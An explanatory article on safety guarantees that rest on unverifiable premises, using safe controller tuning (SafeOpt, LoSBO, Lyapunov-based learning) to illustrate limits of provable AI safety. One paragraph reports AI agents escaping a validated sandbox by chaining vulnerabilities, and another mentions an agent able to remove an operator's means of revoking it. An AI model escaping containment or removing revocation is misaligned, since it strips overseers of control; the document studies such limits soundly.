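# Safety guarantees that depend on unverifiable assumptions: what safe exploration teaches about provable AI safety

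## What does it mean for a safety guarantee to be conditional?

A conditional safety guarantee is a proof or computed bound showing that a system will stay safe if certain statements about the system and its surroundings are true. Such guarantees are common in control engineering and software verification, and central to recent proposals for proving AI systems safe. The term *conditional certificate* covers all of them. A *premise* is a statement that a certificate relies on but does not prove.

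Controller tuning gives an example of a conditional guarantee. A Furuta pendulum is a rod that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm, and a controller has to move the arm so that the rod balances upright. The controller has adjustable settings, and engineers learn how well a setting works by running it on the machine. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tuned such a controller on a real pendulum in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. Their algorithm started from one safe setting. After each experiment, it computed which other settings were safe with high probability and chose the next one only from those. After 20 rounds it had found a much better controller with no safety violations. The theorem that backs this procedure depends on a modelling assumption about the unknown function that links settings to outcomes.

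The theorem matters because a bad trial in Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning a system with few experiments, can do harm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists damage to the system being controlled, a crash that destroys a robot, and harm to a patient whose treatment the algorithm adjusts. In such settings the algorithm's parameters have to be right before the first run, because there is no harmless practice phase to correct them in.

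### From premises to conclusion

Suppose, to simplify, that the controller has a single adjustable gain x. Let f(x) be the smallest clearance, in centimetres, between the moving arm and an obstacle during one run. A run is safe if the clearance stays at 2 cm or more. The engineers accept three premises:

- the starting gain is safe to run;
- the sensor errs by at most 0.2 cm;
- the clearance changes by at most 3 cm when the gain changes by one unit.

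At the starting gain, the sensor reads 5.2 cm. The true clearance there is at least 5.0 cm, and at any gain up to one unit away it is at least 5.0 − 3 = 2.0 cm. Every gain in that range is therefore safe to try, even before anyone has tried it. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for safe tuning, repeats this kind of calculation after each experiment.

Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, gives the general form:

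A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊢ P

The premises A₁ to Aₙ together imply the property P. In the example, P is the statement that no trial brings the clearance below 2 cm. The proof is a subtraction, and it holds for every machine that meets the premises. One can complete it without examining the pendulum, so it does not show whether this pendulum's clearance belongs to the class of functions it covers. If the clearance can change by 6 cm per unit, the subtraction is still valid for that class, but one unit away the guaranteed clearance is 5.0 − 6 = −1 cm, and the arm may hit the obstacle.

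*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for learning systems in general, no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Without such assumptions, a function could take any value between two tested gains.

More testing does not prove the premise either. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, observe that safety is a claim about every input and every number of steps, whereas a passed test settles one case. Their example is a sandbox, an isolated test environment, that OpenAI had tested and validated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from it by chaining vulnerabilities that no test had covered. The premise about 3 cm per unit is also a universal claim, because it covers every pair of gains. The certificate therefore replaces one universal claim with another, which helps only if the engineers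 have better grounds for believing the limit on the rate of change than for believing directly that the machine is safe.

### Consistent premises, true premises and correct proofs

Three questions about a certificate are easy to confuse: whether its premises are consistent with each other, whether they are true of the deployed system, and whether the proof is correct.

Premises are consistent if some possible system could satisfy all of them. If none could, any conclusion follows in classical logic, so the certificate is formally valid but worthless. Gopinath gives the example of a guarantee that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority, combined with an interface rule that lets the agent remove every means of revocation. Each statement looks reasonable alone. A solver can find such conflicts if the premises are written in a sufficiently simple formal language, but finding no conflict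 shows only that the premises *could* hold together.

Whether the premises hold depends on the machine. A limit of 3 cm per unit may be consistent with the other premises and still be false of this pendulum. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) cites a hardware study by Wischnewski and colleagues in which misspecified parameters in the statistical model led to safety violations. Premises can also be true at first and become false later, for instance when a bearing wears. Gopinath notes that a proof of an implication remains a proof when the world changes, but the justification for applying it lapses. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives an example from software agents, where a record in which every payment stays within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees. The paper credits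 Smith, writing in 1985, with the point that a proof can show that a system agrees with someone's model of it, but not that the model fits reality.

The correctness of the proof depends on logic and the tools that check it. Kang and Kim list four conditions that a machine-checked safety proof depends on but does not establish: the checking program accepts only genuine proofs, the underlying mathematical theory is free of contradiction, the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by safety, and the model matches the deployed system. Ordinary mathematics shares the first three. Kang and Kim think nobody working in security can take the fourth for granted, because an adversary will test it. For the pendulum, the proof is one line of arithmetic, so almost all of the doubt is about whether the model matches the real system.

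### Measuring how irregular a function can be

Most of the premises of safe tuning are *regularity assumptions*, which limit how fast or how irregularly an unknown function may vary. Stating them precisely requires four concepts.

A **Lipschitz constant** L is a bound on how much a function can change per unit of distance between inputs. Formally, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′, where d is the distance between them. In the example, L is 3 cm per unit, so the clearances at two gains half a unit apart differ by at most 1.5 cm.

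A **kernel** is a function k(x, x′) that gives how similar the values at two inputs are expected to be. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and the user picks the lengthscale ℓ. With ℓ = 1, the kernel equals 1 for identical gains, 0.61 for gains one unit apart and 0.01 for gains three units apart.

A **Gaussian process** is a statistical model that combines a kernel with past data to give a predicted value and an uncertainty for each input. Suppose that before any run the engineers expect a clearance of 4 cm at every gain, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that one exact measurement then gives 5 cm. With the kernel above, the model predicts 4.61 cm one unit away, with a standard deviation of 0.80 cm, and 4.01 cm three units away, with a standard deviation of 1.00 cm. If the engineers choose ℓ = 3 instead, the prediction three units away becomes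 4.61 cm and its standard deviation falls to 0.80 cm without any new data, so the reported uncertainty is only as reliable as the choice of kernel.

The **RKHS norm** measures how complex a function is relative to a chosen kernel k. Each kernel has a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), a family of functions consisting of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs, and the limits of such sums. For a sum with weights αᵢ at inputs xᵢ, the norm is the square root of Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

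Suppose the clearance is 1 cm above expectation at one gain and 1 cm below it at another. With ℓ = 1, the smallest norm of any function in the family that fits both values is 1.4 if the gains are three units apart, 4.1 if they are half a unit apart, and 20 if they are a tenth of a unit apart. Fitting the same change into a smaller range of gains requires a larger norm. The user assumes an upper bound on this norm, written B.

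L and B play similar roles in the proofs, but L may be easier to judge. An engineer may have an intuition for L when it is expressed in centimetres per unit of gain. B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical characterizations of this norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound, except in trivial cases.

### What evidence can do for a premise

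Some premises can be checked before any experiment. Stenger and colleagues give the example of known constraints, such as stability conditions that can be evaluated with a formula. Engineers can also check in advance whether a kernel is mathematically valid, or whether every gain on the search grid lies within the motor's rated range. Each of these checks relies on either a derivation or a list of cases that the engineers know to be complete.

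Other premises, including L and B, **can be refuted by data but never confirmed**. Suppose the sensor reads 5.2 cm at one gain and 1.0 cm at a gain half a unit away. Allowing for sensor error, the true clearances differ by at least 3.8 cm, a rate of 7.6 cm per unit, so L = 3 is false. But no number of readings consistent with L = 3 can establish it, because the clearance could drop sharply between any two of them.

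*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) explains that the same asymmetry holds for the norm. One can compute the norm of the simplest function that passes through a finite set of exact measurements, and the true function's norm is at least that large. Data alone therefore give a lower bound on B but no upper bound. The lower bound also depends on where the engineers measure. In the earlier illustration, two measurements that differ by 2 cm prove a norm of at least 20 if they are a tenth of a unit apart, but only at least 1.4 if they are three units apart.

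A safety guarantee can also depend on assumptions about measurement noise. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) point out that most safe tuning algorithms assume noise with the same spread at every setting and few extreme errors, and that this assumption does not hold in many relevant applications.

Evidence that a premise is false can come too late to prevent an accident. If the premises together imply that a trial is safe and the trial turns out to be unsafe, at least one premise was false. The reading of 1.0 cm, for example, disproves L = 3, but it is also the accident that the certificate was meant to rule out.

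Finally, some premises rest on **judgement alone**. No experiment on the pendulum can show that clearance is the right measure of safety, or that a margin of 2 cm is enough. Similarly, assumptions about human motives and future institutions may resist direct verification, according to Gopinath. A premise that looks technical can also belong to this group. Suppose a user assumes only that the unknown function belongs to the family generated by the chosen kernel, and names no bound B. For the usual kernels, some member of the family passes through any finite set of exact measurements, as Wenzel and colleagues note, so no finite data set can contradict the assumption.

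### What the guarantee promises if the premises hold

Certificates also differ in how strong their conclusions are. A **deterministic** guarantee rules out every violation. Fiedler and colleagues prove one for an algorithm that uses only a Lipschitz constant, a bound on the sensor error and a safe starting set. If all three are valid, every setting the algorithm tries is certain to be safe. The guarantee in the clearance example is also deterministic.

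A **high-probability** guarantee allows a chance of error δ, the *failure probability*. The usual version draws a band around the Gaussian process prediction that extends β standard deviations to each side, where β is the *confidence multiplier*. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies inside this band at all inputs and in all rounds. The probability concerns the random noise in the measurements, as Fiedler and colleagues stress; the unknown function is fixed. If the premises are true and δ = 0.01, the band would fail somewhere in at most about one in a hundred repeated tuning campaigns. That one per cent does not cover the chance that B is wrong, because the formula for β takes B as given.

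The pendulum experiment used a different kind of probability, one that covers the unknown function as well as the noise. Tokmak and colleagues treated the function as a random draw from a distribution that the user specifies, so the guarantee depends on that distribution being right.

A **long-run-rate** guarantee limits only the share of trials that go wrong. Unlike SafeOpt, the method in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) needs no assumption about the constraint function, but the user must set a target violation rate above zero. At a rate of 5 per cent, 200 trials may include ten unsafe ones. This guarantee is useful when an unsafe trial only wastes an experimental run, but not when the first one would break the machine.

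### Provable AI safety

"Provable AI safety" is the proposal to obtain certificates of this general kind for AI systems. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, describes programmes, including the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, that aim to design systems guaranteed to meet a *specification*, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. A specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Researchers would translate parts of what a model has learned into formally verified code, build mathematical models of how an AI system affects its environment, and assemble large systems from small verified components. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds such a programme. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme's original aim, in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI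 can deliver economic value in safety-critical domains under mathematical safety guarantees, and that the agency's thinking has since evolved. The *Singapore Consensus* says formal verification provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but that existing methods could not yet, as of 2025, give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems.

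## How does safe exploration turn a smoothness bound into a safety guarantee?

Safe exploration uses a Lipschitz constant to extend a lower bound at one input to nearby inputs, as in the clearance calculation for the pendulum. SafeOpt gets the lower bound from a Gaussian process, while a later algorithm, LoSBO, needs only the sensor's maximum error to compute it. A method built on Lyapunov functions applies similar reasoning to systems in motion, where an action that looks harmless can cause a fall several steps later.

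### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for problems in which every trial has to be acceptable. One of its applications is spinal cord therapy, where implanted electrodes stimulate the nerves and a bad pattern can be painful.

The algorithm searches a finite list of inputs for the one that maximizes an unknown function f. Each trial of an input x returns f(x) plus noise, and f(x) must be at least the safety threshold h in every trial. For the pendulum, x is the gain, f(x) is the clearance and h is 2 cm.

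Before the first trial, the user supplies the list of inputs, a kernel, a Lipschitz constant L, the threshold h and a set S₀ of safe inputs. The user also needs a confidence multiplier β, which requires further assumptions. SafeOpt cannot find the first safe input itself, because without S₀ any first trial could be unsafe. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), robotics engineers can often get safe but poorly performing settings from a simulation or domain knowledge.

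Each round t then has four steps.

1. The Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every input. SafeOpt forms the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) and intersects it with the intervals from earlier rounds, so the bounds can only tighten. The ends of the resulting interval are the lower bound ℓₜ(x) and the upper bound uₜ(x). For inputs in S₀, the lower bound starts at h.
2. SafeOpt computes the safe set Sₜ. An input x′ belongs to it if some input x in the previous safe set satisfies ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. If the clearance at a certified gain is at least 3.5 cm and L is 3 cm per unit, every gain up to 0.5 units away qualifies, because 3.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.
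3. Within the safe set, SafeOpt picks out two kinds of candidates. *Maximizers* are inputs that could still be the best: their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. *Expanders* are inputs that could enlarge the safe set: if f were as high as the upper bound there, at least one new input would qualify.
4. SafeOpt tries the candidate with the widest interval, records the reading and updates the model.

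Suppose three gains are certified, with a clearance between 3.0 and 3.6 cm at gain A, between 2.8 and 4.5 cm at gain B, and between 2.1 and 2.9 cm at gain C. A and B are maximizers. C is not, because A is certain to be better, but C is an expander if an uncertified gain lies within (2.9 − 2)/3 = 0.3 units of it. SafeOpt tries B first because its interval is the widest. If the new reading narrows that interval to between 3.4 and 3.8 cm and C is an expander, C now has the widest interval, so SafeOpt tries it next to try to enlarge the safe set.

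The safety proof takes one line per new input. Assume that f lies inside its intervals at all inputs and in all rounds, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ if β is large enough. For any x′ that enters the safe set through x,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality follows from the definition of a Lipschitz constant. The second holds because ℓₜ(x) is a true lower bound, and the third is the rule in step 2. The inputs in S₀ are safe by assumption, so every input SafeOpt tries is safe.

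The theorem of Sui and colleagues also shows that, after a finite number of rounds, SafeOpt identifies an input whose value is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best value it can safely reach. This reachable best may be well below the overall best. For example, if two ranges of safe gains are separated by a range in which the arm hits the obstacle, SafeOpt cannot get from one safe range to the other, because with a valid L it never certifies a gain in between.

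Sui and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 100 functions drawn at random from a Gaussian process and estimated L from the slopes of functions drawn from the same process, so those premises were close to true by design. They also tested it on recordings of muscle responses in rats with spinal cord injuries, and fitted the kernel to data from 351 stimulations. A standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose stimulation patterns below the threshold, while SafeOpt rarely did and still explored much of what it could safely reach.

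Later versions changed what counts as safe and how the algorithm certifies it. In the original, f is both the quantity to maximize and the quantity that must stay above h. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated the two for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, so that a controller could be tuned for accuracy under several safety constraints. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the Lipschitz constant and counts an input as safe if its own interval lies above the threshold, so safety depends entirely on whether the intervals are wide enough. Its experiments used β = 2.

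### How wide the intervals have to be

The most common formula for β in the analysis of SafeOpt and its variants comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*:

βₜ = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here, large measurement errors must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The term γₜ₋₁ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that t − 1 readings could reveal about the function. One can calculate or bound it from the kernel and the set of inputs. The user chooses the failure probability δ, and B is the assumed upper bound on the RKHS norm of f.

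To see why the norm appears as a separate term, write the model's prediction at x as a weighted sum of readings, μ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, with all values measured as deviations from the prior expectation. Each reading is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the sensor error. The prediction error then has two parts:

f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σᵢ wᵢf(xᵢ)] − Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ

The second part comes from the noise and leads to the square root in the formula. The first part would remain even with a perfect sensor, because the model has to fill in values between the inputs tried. In the RKHS, the value of f at a point is the inner product of f with the kernel centred there. The first part is therefore the inner product of f with k(x, ·) − Σᵢ wᵢk(xᵢ, ·), a function whose norm is at most σ(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first part is at most ‖f‖·σ(x), where ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm of f.

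The formula needs ‖f‖, but f is unknown, so the user has to supply a number B in its place. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) stress that B is an input to the algorithm as well as part of its analysis. Many learning theorems assume only that the norm is finite, but SafeOpt needs a value for B to compute its intervals.

For the pendulum, suppose again that the engineers expect a clearance of 4 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and that the first reading is 5.2 cm. The theorem behind the formula requires the model to assume a noise variance of at least 1, even though this sensor errs by at most 0.2 cm. With a variance of exactly 1, the model predicts 4.6 cm at the starting gain, halfway between expectation and reading, with a standard deviation of 0.71 cm. For R = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the noise term in β is 0.69. The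 choice of B then decides how far the safe set extends:

| B | β | Lower bound on the clearance | Distance certified (L = 3, h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 3.40 cm | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 2.70 cm | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 1.99 cm | none |

The reading is compatible with all three rows because it rules out only values of B below 1. The failure probability δ affects β much less than B does. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises β by only 0.23, while raising B by one raises β by one.

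B also limits the slope. Chowdhury and Gopalan point out that the difference between two values of a function in the RKHS is at most its norm times the distance between the corresponding kernels. For the kernel exp(−d²/2ℓ²), this gives a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ, or 2 cm per unit when B = 2 and ℓ = 1. Bounding the norm is a stronger assumption than bounding the slope, because some functions with bounded slope are outside the RKHS. For example, |x| satisfies L = 1, but it has a kink, and every function in this kernel's RKHS is smooth.

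The original SafeOpt paper used an older formula with very large constants. In the pendulum example, with B = 2, it gives a multiplier of about 124 instead of 2.69, which makes the interval too wide to certify anything new. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that such conservatism led programmers to replace the formula with fixed values such as 2, 3 or 4, to which the theorem does not apply. Newer formulas are tighter and easier to compute, in some cases because they replace γ with a quantity calculated from the inputs actually tried, but they still contain the norm bound B. The confidence radius in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) begins with √λ·B, where λ is a setting of the algorithm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds B in the same way as Chowdhury and Gopalan.

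### LoSBO: a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound

Fiedler and colleagues designed LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, so that safety no longer depends on the Gaussian process. They kept the rest of SafeOpt and changed the rule for the safe set:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {x : yₜ₋₁ − E − L·d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h}

In this rule, xₜ₋₁ is the last input tried, yₜ₋₁ is the reading there, and E is the largest error the sensor can make. In the first round there is no reading, so the safe set is S₀.

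Take a reading of 1.0, a noise bound E of 0.1, a Lipschitz constant L of 2 and a threshold h of 0. The true value at the input tried is at least 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and it can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. An input at distance d is therefore certified if

1.0 − 0.1 − 2d ≥ 0, that is, d ≤ 0.45.

Every input within 0.45 of the one tried is safe, and the algorithm may choose any of these next. Suppose the first input was x = 0 and the next is x = 0.4, where the reading is 0.7. The true value there is at least 0.6, which certifies every input within 0.3, so the safe set now reaches x = 0.7. A reading of 0.3 would have certified only inputs within 0.1, up to x = 0.5. With two adjustable settings, each reading certifies a disc instead of an interval, and the safe set is the union of these discs and S₀.

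The full proof is a short induction. The claim is that f(x) ≥ h for every x in Sₜ, for every t.

*Start.* For S₀ the claim is a premise, and in the first round the safe set is S₀.

*Step.* Assume the claim for Sₜ₋₁ and take any x in Sₜ. If x was already in Sₜ₋₁, the assumption gives f(x) ≥ h. Otherwise x satisfies the inequality in the rule. The reading was yₜ₋₁ = f(xₜ₋₁) + εₜ₋₁, where the error εₜ₋₁ is at most E. Therefore

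f(x) ≥ f(xₜ₋₁) − L·d(xₜ₋₁, x)
 = yₜ₋₁ − εₜ₋₁ − L·d(xₜ₋₁, x)
 ≥ yₜ₋₁ − E − L·d(xₜ₋₁, x)
 ≥ h.

The four lines use, in order, the Lipschitz constant, the definition of a reading, the noise bound and the rule. Since LoSBO tries only inputs in Sₜ, every trial is safe. ∎

The proof uses the noise bound only to limit how far a reading can exceed the true value. Readings that are too low make LoSBO cautious, but a reading that is too high by more than E can put an unsafe input into the safe set, where it stays because the rule only adds inputs. An unsafe input in S₀ does less damage. The algorithm may try it, but certificates derived from readings remain valid because they don't depend on the tried input being safe.

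Fiedler and colleagues note that sensor error can make a safe trial look like a violation. If the true value at some input is just above the threshold, an error of −0.1 can produce a reading below it, and an operator who sees that reading might trigger an emergency stop. Setting E to twice the sensor's maximum error prevents this for newly certified inputs but makes the safe set smaller. In the example, the certified distance shrinks from 0.45 to 0.40.

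LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe input to try next. A poor model may slow the search but does not make it unsafe, so users can adjust the kernel and β as they like during a run. However, SafeOpt's proof that it approaches the best reachable input does not carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly in some contrived cases, although they saw no such cases in their experiments.

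LoSBO can also certify more from the same reading. The first pendulum calculation used LoSBO's rule and certified every gain within 1.0 unit, compared with 0.23 for SafeOpt with B = 2. The advantage comes from assuming a firm limit E on sensor error, whereas SafeOpt's formula also allows unbounded noise, such as normally distributed errors, for which no finite E is valid. LoSBO thus replaces an assumption about an abstract norm with a stricter one about the sensor. That is a good trade for most engineers, who can learn about sensor error from a data sheet or a calibration test but can't learn about an RKHS norm from either. Fiedler and colleagues write that L can also come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, but that practitioners have to judge this case by case.

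### Lyapunov functions: safety for a system in motion

SafeOpt and LoSBO treat a whole experiment as one trial with one safety value. But a controller that learns while the machine is moving has to determine whether the machine can recover from the state its next action leads to. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this case in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*.

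The test system is an inverted pendulum, whose *state* consists of its angle and its speed. A *policy* is a rule that selects the motor's torque from the state. The motor is too weak to stop the pendulum from falling once it tilts past a certain angle, whatever the policy does. Safety means staying inside the policy's *region of attraction*, a set of states from which the policy brings the pendulum back upright while keeping its state within the set.

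A **Lyapunov function** v makes it possible to establish such a region by checking single steps instead of simulating the future. It assigns to each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For mechanical systems, energy is often a good choice. Suppose that one step under the policy lowers v from every state with v(x) ≤ c except the goal. The system can then never leave this set, because leaving would require v to rise above c. If the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, the system also converges to the goal. For example, if each step multiplies the distance from the goal by 0.8, v(x) = x² falls by 36 per cent per step, and every starting point leads to the goal.

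Checking that single step is still hard because the engineers do not know exactly where a step leads, and there are infinitely many states to check.

For the unknown dynamics, the method uses a Gaussian process. The real dynamics are the sum of a known prior model, for instance one from textbook physics, and an unknown model error g. From data, the Gaussian process predicts the next state, with an error of at most βσ(x). If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, the value of v after the step is at most

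u(x) = v(predicted next state) + L_v·β·σ(x).

For the infinite number of states, the method checks a grid. Let τ be the grid spacing, in the sense that every state lies within distance τ of some grid point. Berkenkamp and colleagues require a stricter decrease at the grid points than the theorem about Lyapunov functions does:

u(x) < v(x) − L_Δv·τ, where L_Δv = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v

L_f is a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics and L_π one for the policy. The margin L_Δv·τ covers everything that can change between a grid point and a state at distance τ from it:

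- The policy may select a different action, but the action changes by at most L_π·τ, so state and action together change by at most (L_π + 1)·τ.
- The next state then changes by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ, and its value of v by at most L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ.
- The value of v before the step changes by at most L_v·τ.

Adding the two changes in v gives L_Δv·τ. If v falls by more than this at a grid point, it also falls at every state within distance τ of that point, and every state is within τ of some grid point.

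With L_v = 1, L_f = 1.2, L_π = 2 and τ = 0.01, the constant L_Δv is 1.2 × 3 + 1 = 4.6 and the margin is 0.046. Suppose v is 0.50 at a grid point and at most 0.44 after one step. The check succeeds because 0.44 < 0.50 − 0.046 = 0.454. On a grid with twice the spacing, the margin is 0.092 and the same point fails, although the pendulum is unchanged. Finer grids require more computation, because halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 4 for a state with two components and by 64 for a state with six.

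The grid check cannot succeed near the goal, because wherever v(x) is smaller than the margin, passing would require v to become negative after one step, which is impossible. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the initial bounds so that the starting policy passes the check by definition. Safety near the goal therefore depends on a separate assumption that the starting policy already stabilizes the system there.

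Learning then proceeds much as in SafeOpt. The algorithm considers only state–action pairs for which u is at most c, so that the next state remains inside the certified region, and picks the one with the most uncertain prediction. The current policy serves as a backup that brings the system back. As new data shrink σ, more grid points pass the check, and the algorithm can choose a better policy with a larger certified region.

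The Lipschitz constants in L_Δv differ in how well one can know them. Engineers choose v and the policy, so they can calculate bounds for L_v and L_π, even when the policy is a neural network. L_f describes the physical system. It follows from the prior model together with an assumption about g, which must have an RKHS norm of at most B_g. The same number appears in the confidence multiplier,

βₙ = B_g + 4s√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

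where s limits the measurement noise. A good prior model helps, because g is then small, but the engineers still have to say how small. The same question remains open in newer methods. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a simulator as one possible prior model, in which case B has to cover the gap between simulator and reality.

In the simulated experiment, the prior model had too low a mass and no friction, and its best policy kept the pendulum upright only near the vertical. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown considerably but still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum had never fallen. For this run, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. They note that this gives a high probability of a correct check at each state separately, not at all states together. The theorem does not cover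 this run because its guarantee is for all states together.

### Which step uses which premise

The table lists the premises of the three safety proofs and what each premise does. The SafeOpt entries are based on Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula for β. All three methods need a Lipschitz constant for something the engineers did not build and can observe only at the points they try.

| Premise | SafeOpt | LoSBO | Lyapunov method |
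|---|---|---|---|
| Safe start | All inputs in S₀ are safe: start of the induction | All inputs in S₀ are safe: start of the induction | The starting policy stabilizes the system near the goal: supplies the first safe data and covers states where the grid check cannot succeed |
| Lipschitz constant of the unknown function | Extends a lower bound from a certified input to its neighbours | Extends a lower bound from the last input tried to its neighbours | L_f limits how far apart two nearby states can be after one step |
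| Limit on noise | Large errors are rare (R): second term of β | No error exceeds E: turns a reading into a lower bound | Large errors are rare (s): second term of β |
| The function belongs to the kernel's family | Makes the norm finite, so that the intervals can be valid | Not needed for safety | Same as SafeOpt, for the model error g |
| Bound on the RKHS norm | B is the first term of β | Not needed for safety | B_g is the first term of β and helps to determine L_f |
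| The system does not change during learning | Lets the model combine old and new readings and keep old bounds | Keeps earlier inputs in the safe set | Lets the model combine old and new readings |
| The state is fully measured, and the same state and action always lead to the same next state | Not needed | Not needed | Lets the model predict the next state and v after the step |
| v is a valid Lyapunov function with constant L_v | Not needed | Not needed | Turns a decrease in one step into safety for all time; L_v converts distances between states into changes in v |
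| Lipschitz constant of the policy (L_π) | Not needed | Not needed | Limits how much the action changes between grid points |
| Every state lies within τ of a grid point | Not needed | Not needed | Extends the check from the grid to all states |
| The safety measure is the right one | f(x) ≥ h means that a trial is harmless: gives the conclusion its meaning | Same as SafeOpt | Staying in the region of attraction means that no harm occurs: gives the conclusion its meaning |

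## What happens when the assumed bound is wrong?

If a premise is false, the safety proofs for SafeOpt and LoSBO are still correct but don't apply to the machine. In the LoSBO example, a reading of 1.0, a sensor error of at most 0.1 and an assumed Lipschitz constant of 2 certified every input within 0.45 of the one tried. If the function can actually change by 4 per unit, its value at the tried input is still at least 0.9, but at a distance of 0.45 it could be as low as 0.9 − 4 × 0.45 = −0.9, which is below the threshold of 0. With the correct constant, LoSBO would have certified only inputs within 0.225, so the outer half of the certified range may be unsafe.

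A higher reading makes the possible violation larger because it extends the certified range, and the effect of underestimating the slope grows with distance. After a reading of 2.0, for example, LoSBO with L = 2 certifies inputs up to 0.95 away. If the true slope is 4, the true value there may be 1.9 − 4 × 0.95 = −1.9.

### A fixed β implies a norm bound

SafeOpt also needs the norm bound B, and most users avoid choosing one by fixing the confidence multiplier β at a constant such as 2. That choice still implies a claim about the norm. For exact measurements, Wenzel and colleagues give a sharp limit on the model's error, which in the notation used here is

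|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)·√(‖f‖² − ‖μ‖²)

where ‖μ‖ is the RKHS norm of the prediction and all values are deviations from the prior expectation. A band with β = 2 is therefore certain to contain f only if the square root is at most 2.

In the pendulum example, the model has a prior mean clearance of 4 cm at every gain and one exact measurement of 5 cm. Its prediction has a norm of 1, so setting β = 2 assumes that ‖f‖ is at most √5, or about 2.2. One unit away from the measurement, the model predicts 4.61 cm with a standard deviation of 0.80 cm, which puts the lower edge of the band at 3.0 cm. A version of SafeOpt that uses no Lipschitz constant would try this gain because the lower edge is above the safety threshold of 2 cm. But if the true norm is 4, the clearance there can be as low as 1.5 cm.

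Fiedler and colleagues measured how often such a band fails. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with an RKHS norm of 10, using the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), with a length scale ℓ of about 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 readings with a noise variance of 0.01, and they gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel, length scale and noise variance. They counted a data set as a failure if the function left the band at any point of a fine grid. With β = 2, the average was 2,727 failures per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

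Such a large spread means that the failure rate differed widely between functions. If every function had the same rate, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 45. With a mean of 2,727, the highest possible standard deviation is about 4,450, which would occur only if the band failed on every data set for some functions and on none for the rest. The observed value is not far below that maximum, so the band must have failed on most data sets for some functions and only rarely for many others. A user who has seen β = 2 work on one machine therefore has little reason to expect it to work on the next.

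### Safety violations in simulation

A function can leave the band without causing harm, for instance by rising above it or by leaving it at an input that the algorithm never tries. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself on one function of the same kind. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe, and set the Lipschitz constant 10 per cent above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid. Each setting got 10,000 runs with fresh noise:

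- With β fixed at 2, 2,862 runs violated the safety constraint.
- With a valid formula for β, δ = 0.01 and the true norm of 10, no run did.
- With the same formula and δ, but an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs did.

A certificate with δ = 0.01 would allow about 100 violations in 10,000 runs if its premises were true. The 1,338 violations occurred with only one false premise, the value of B. The formula adds B to a noise term, so lowering B from 10 to 2.5 narrows the band by 7.5 standard deviations on each side.

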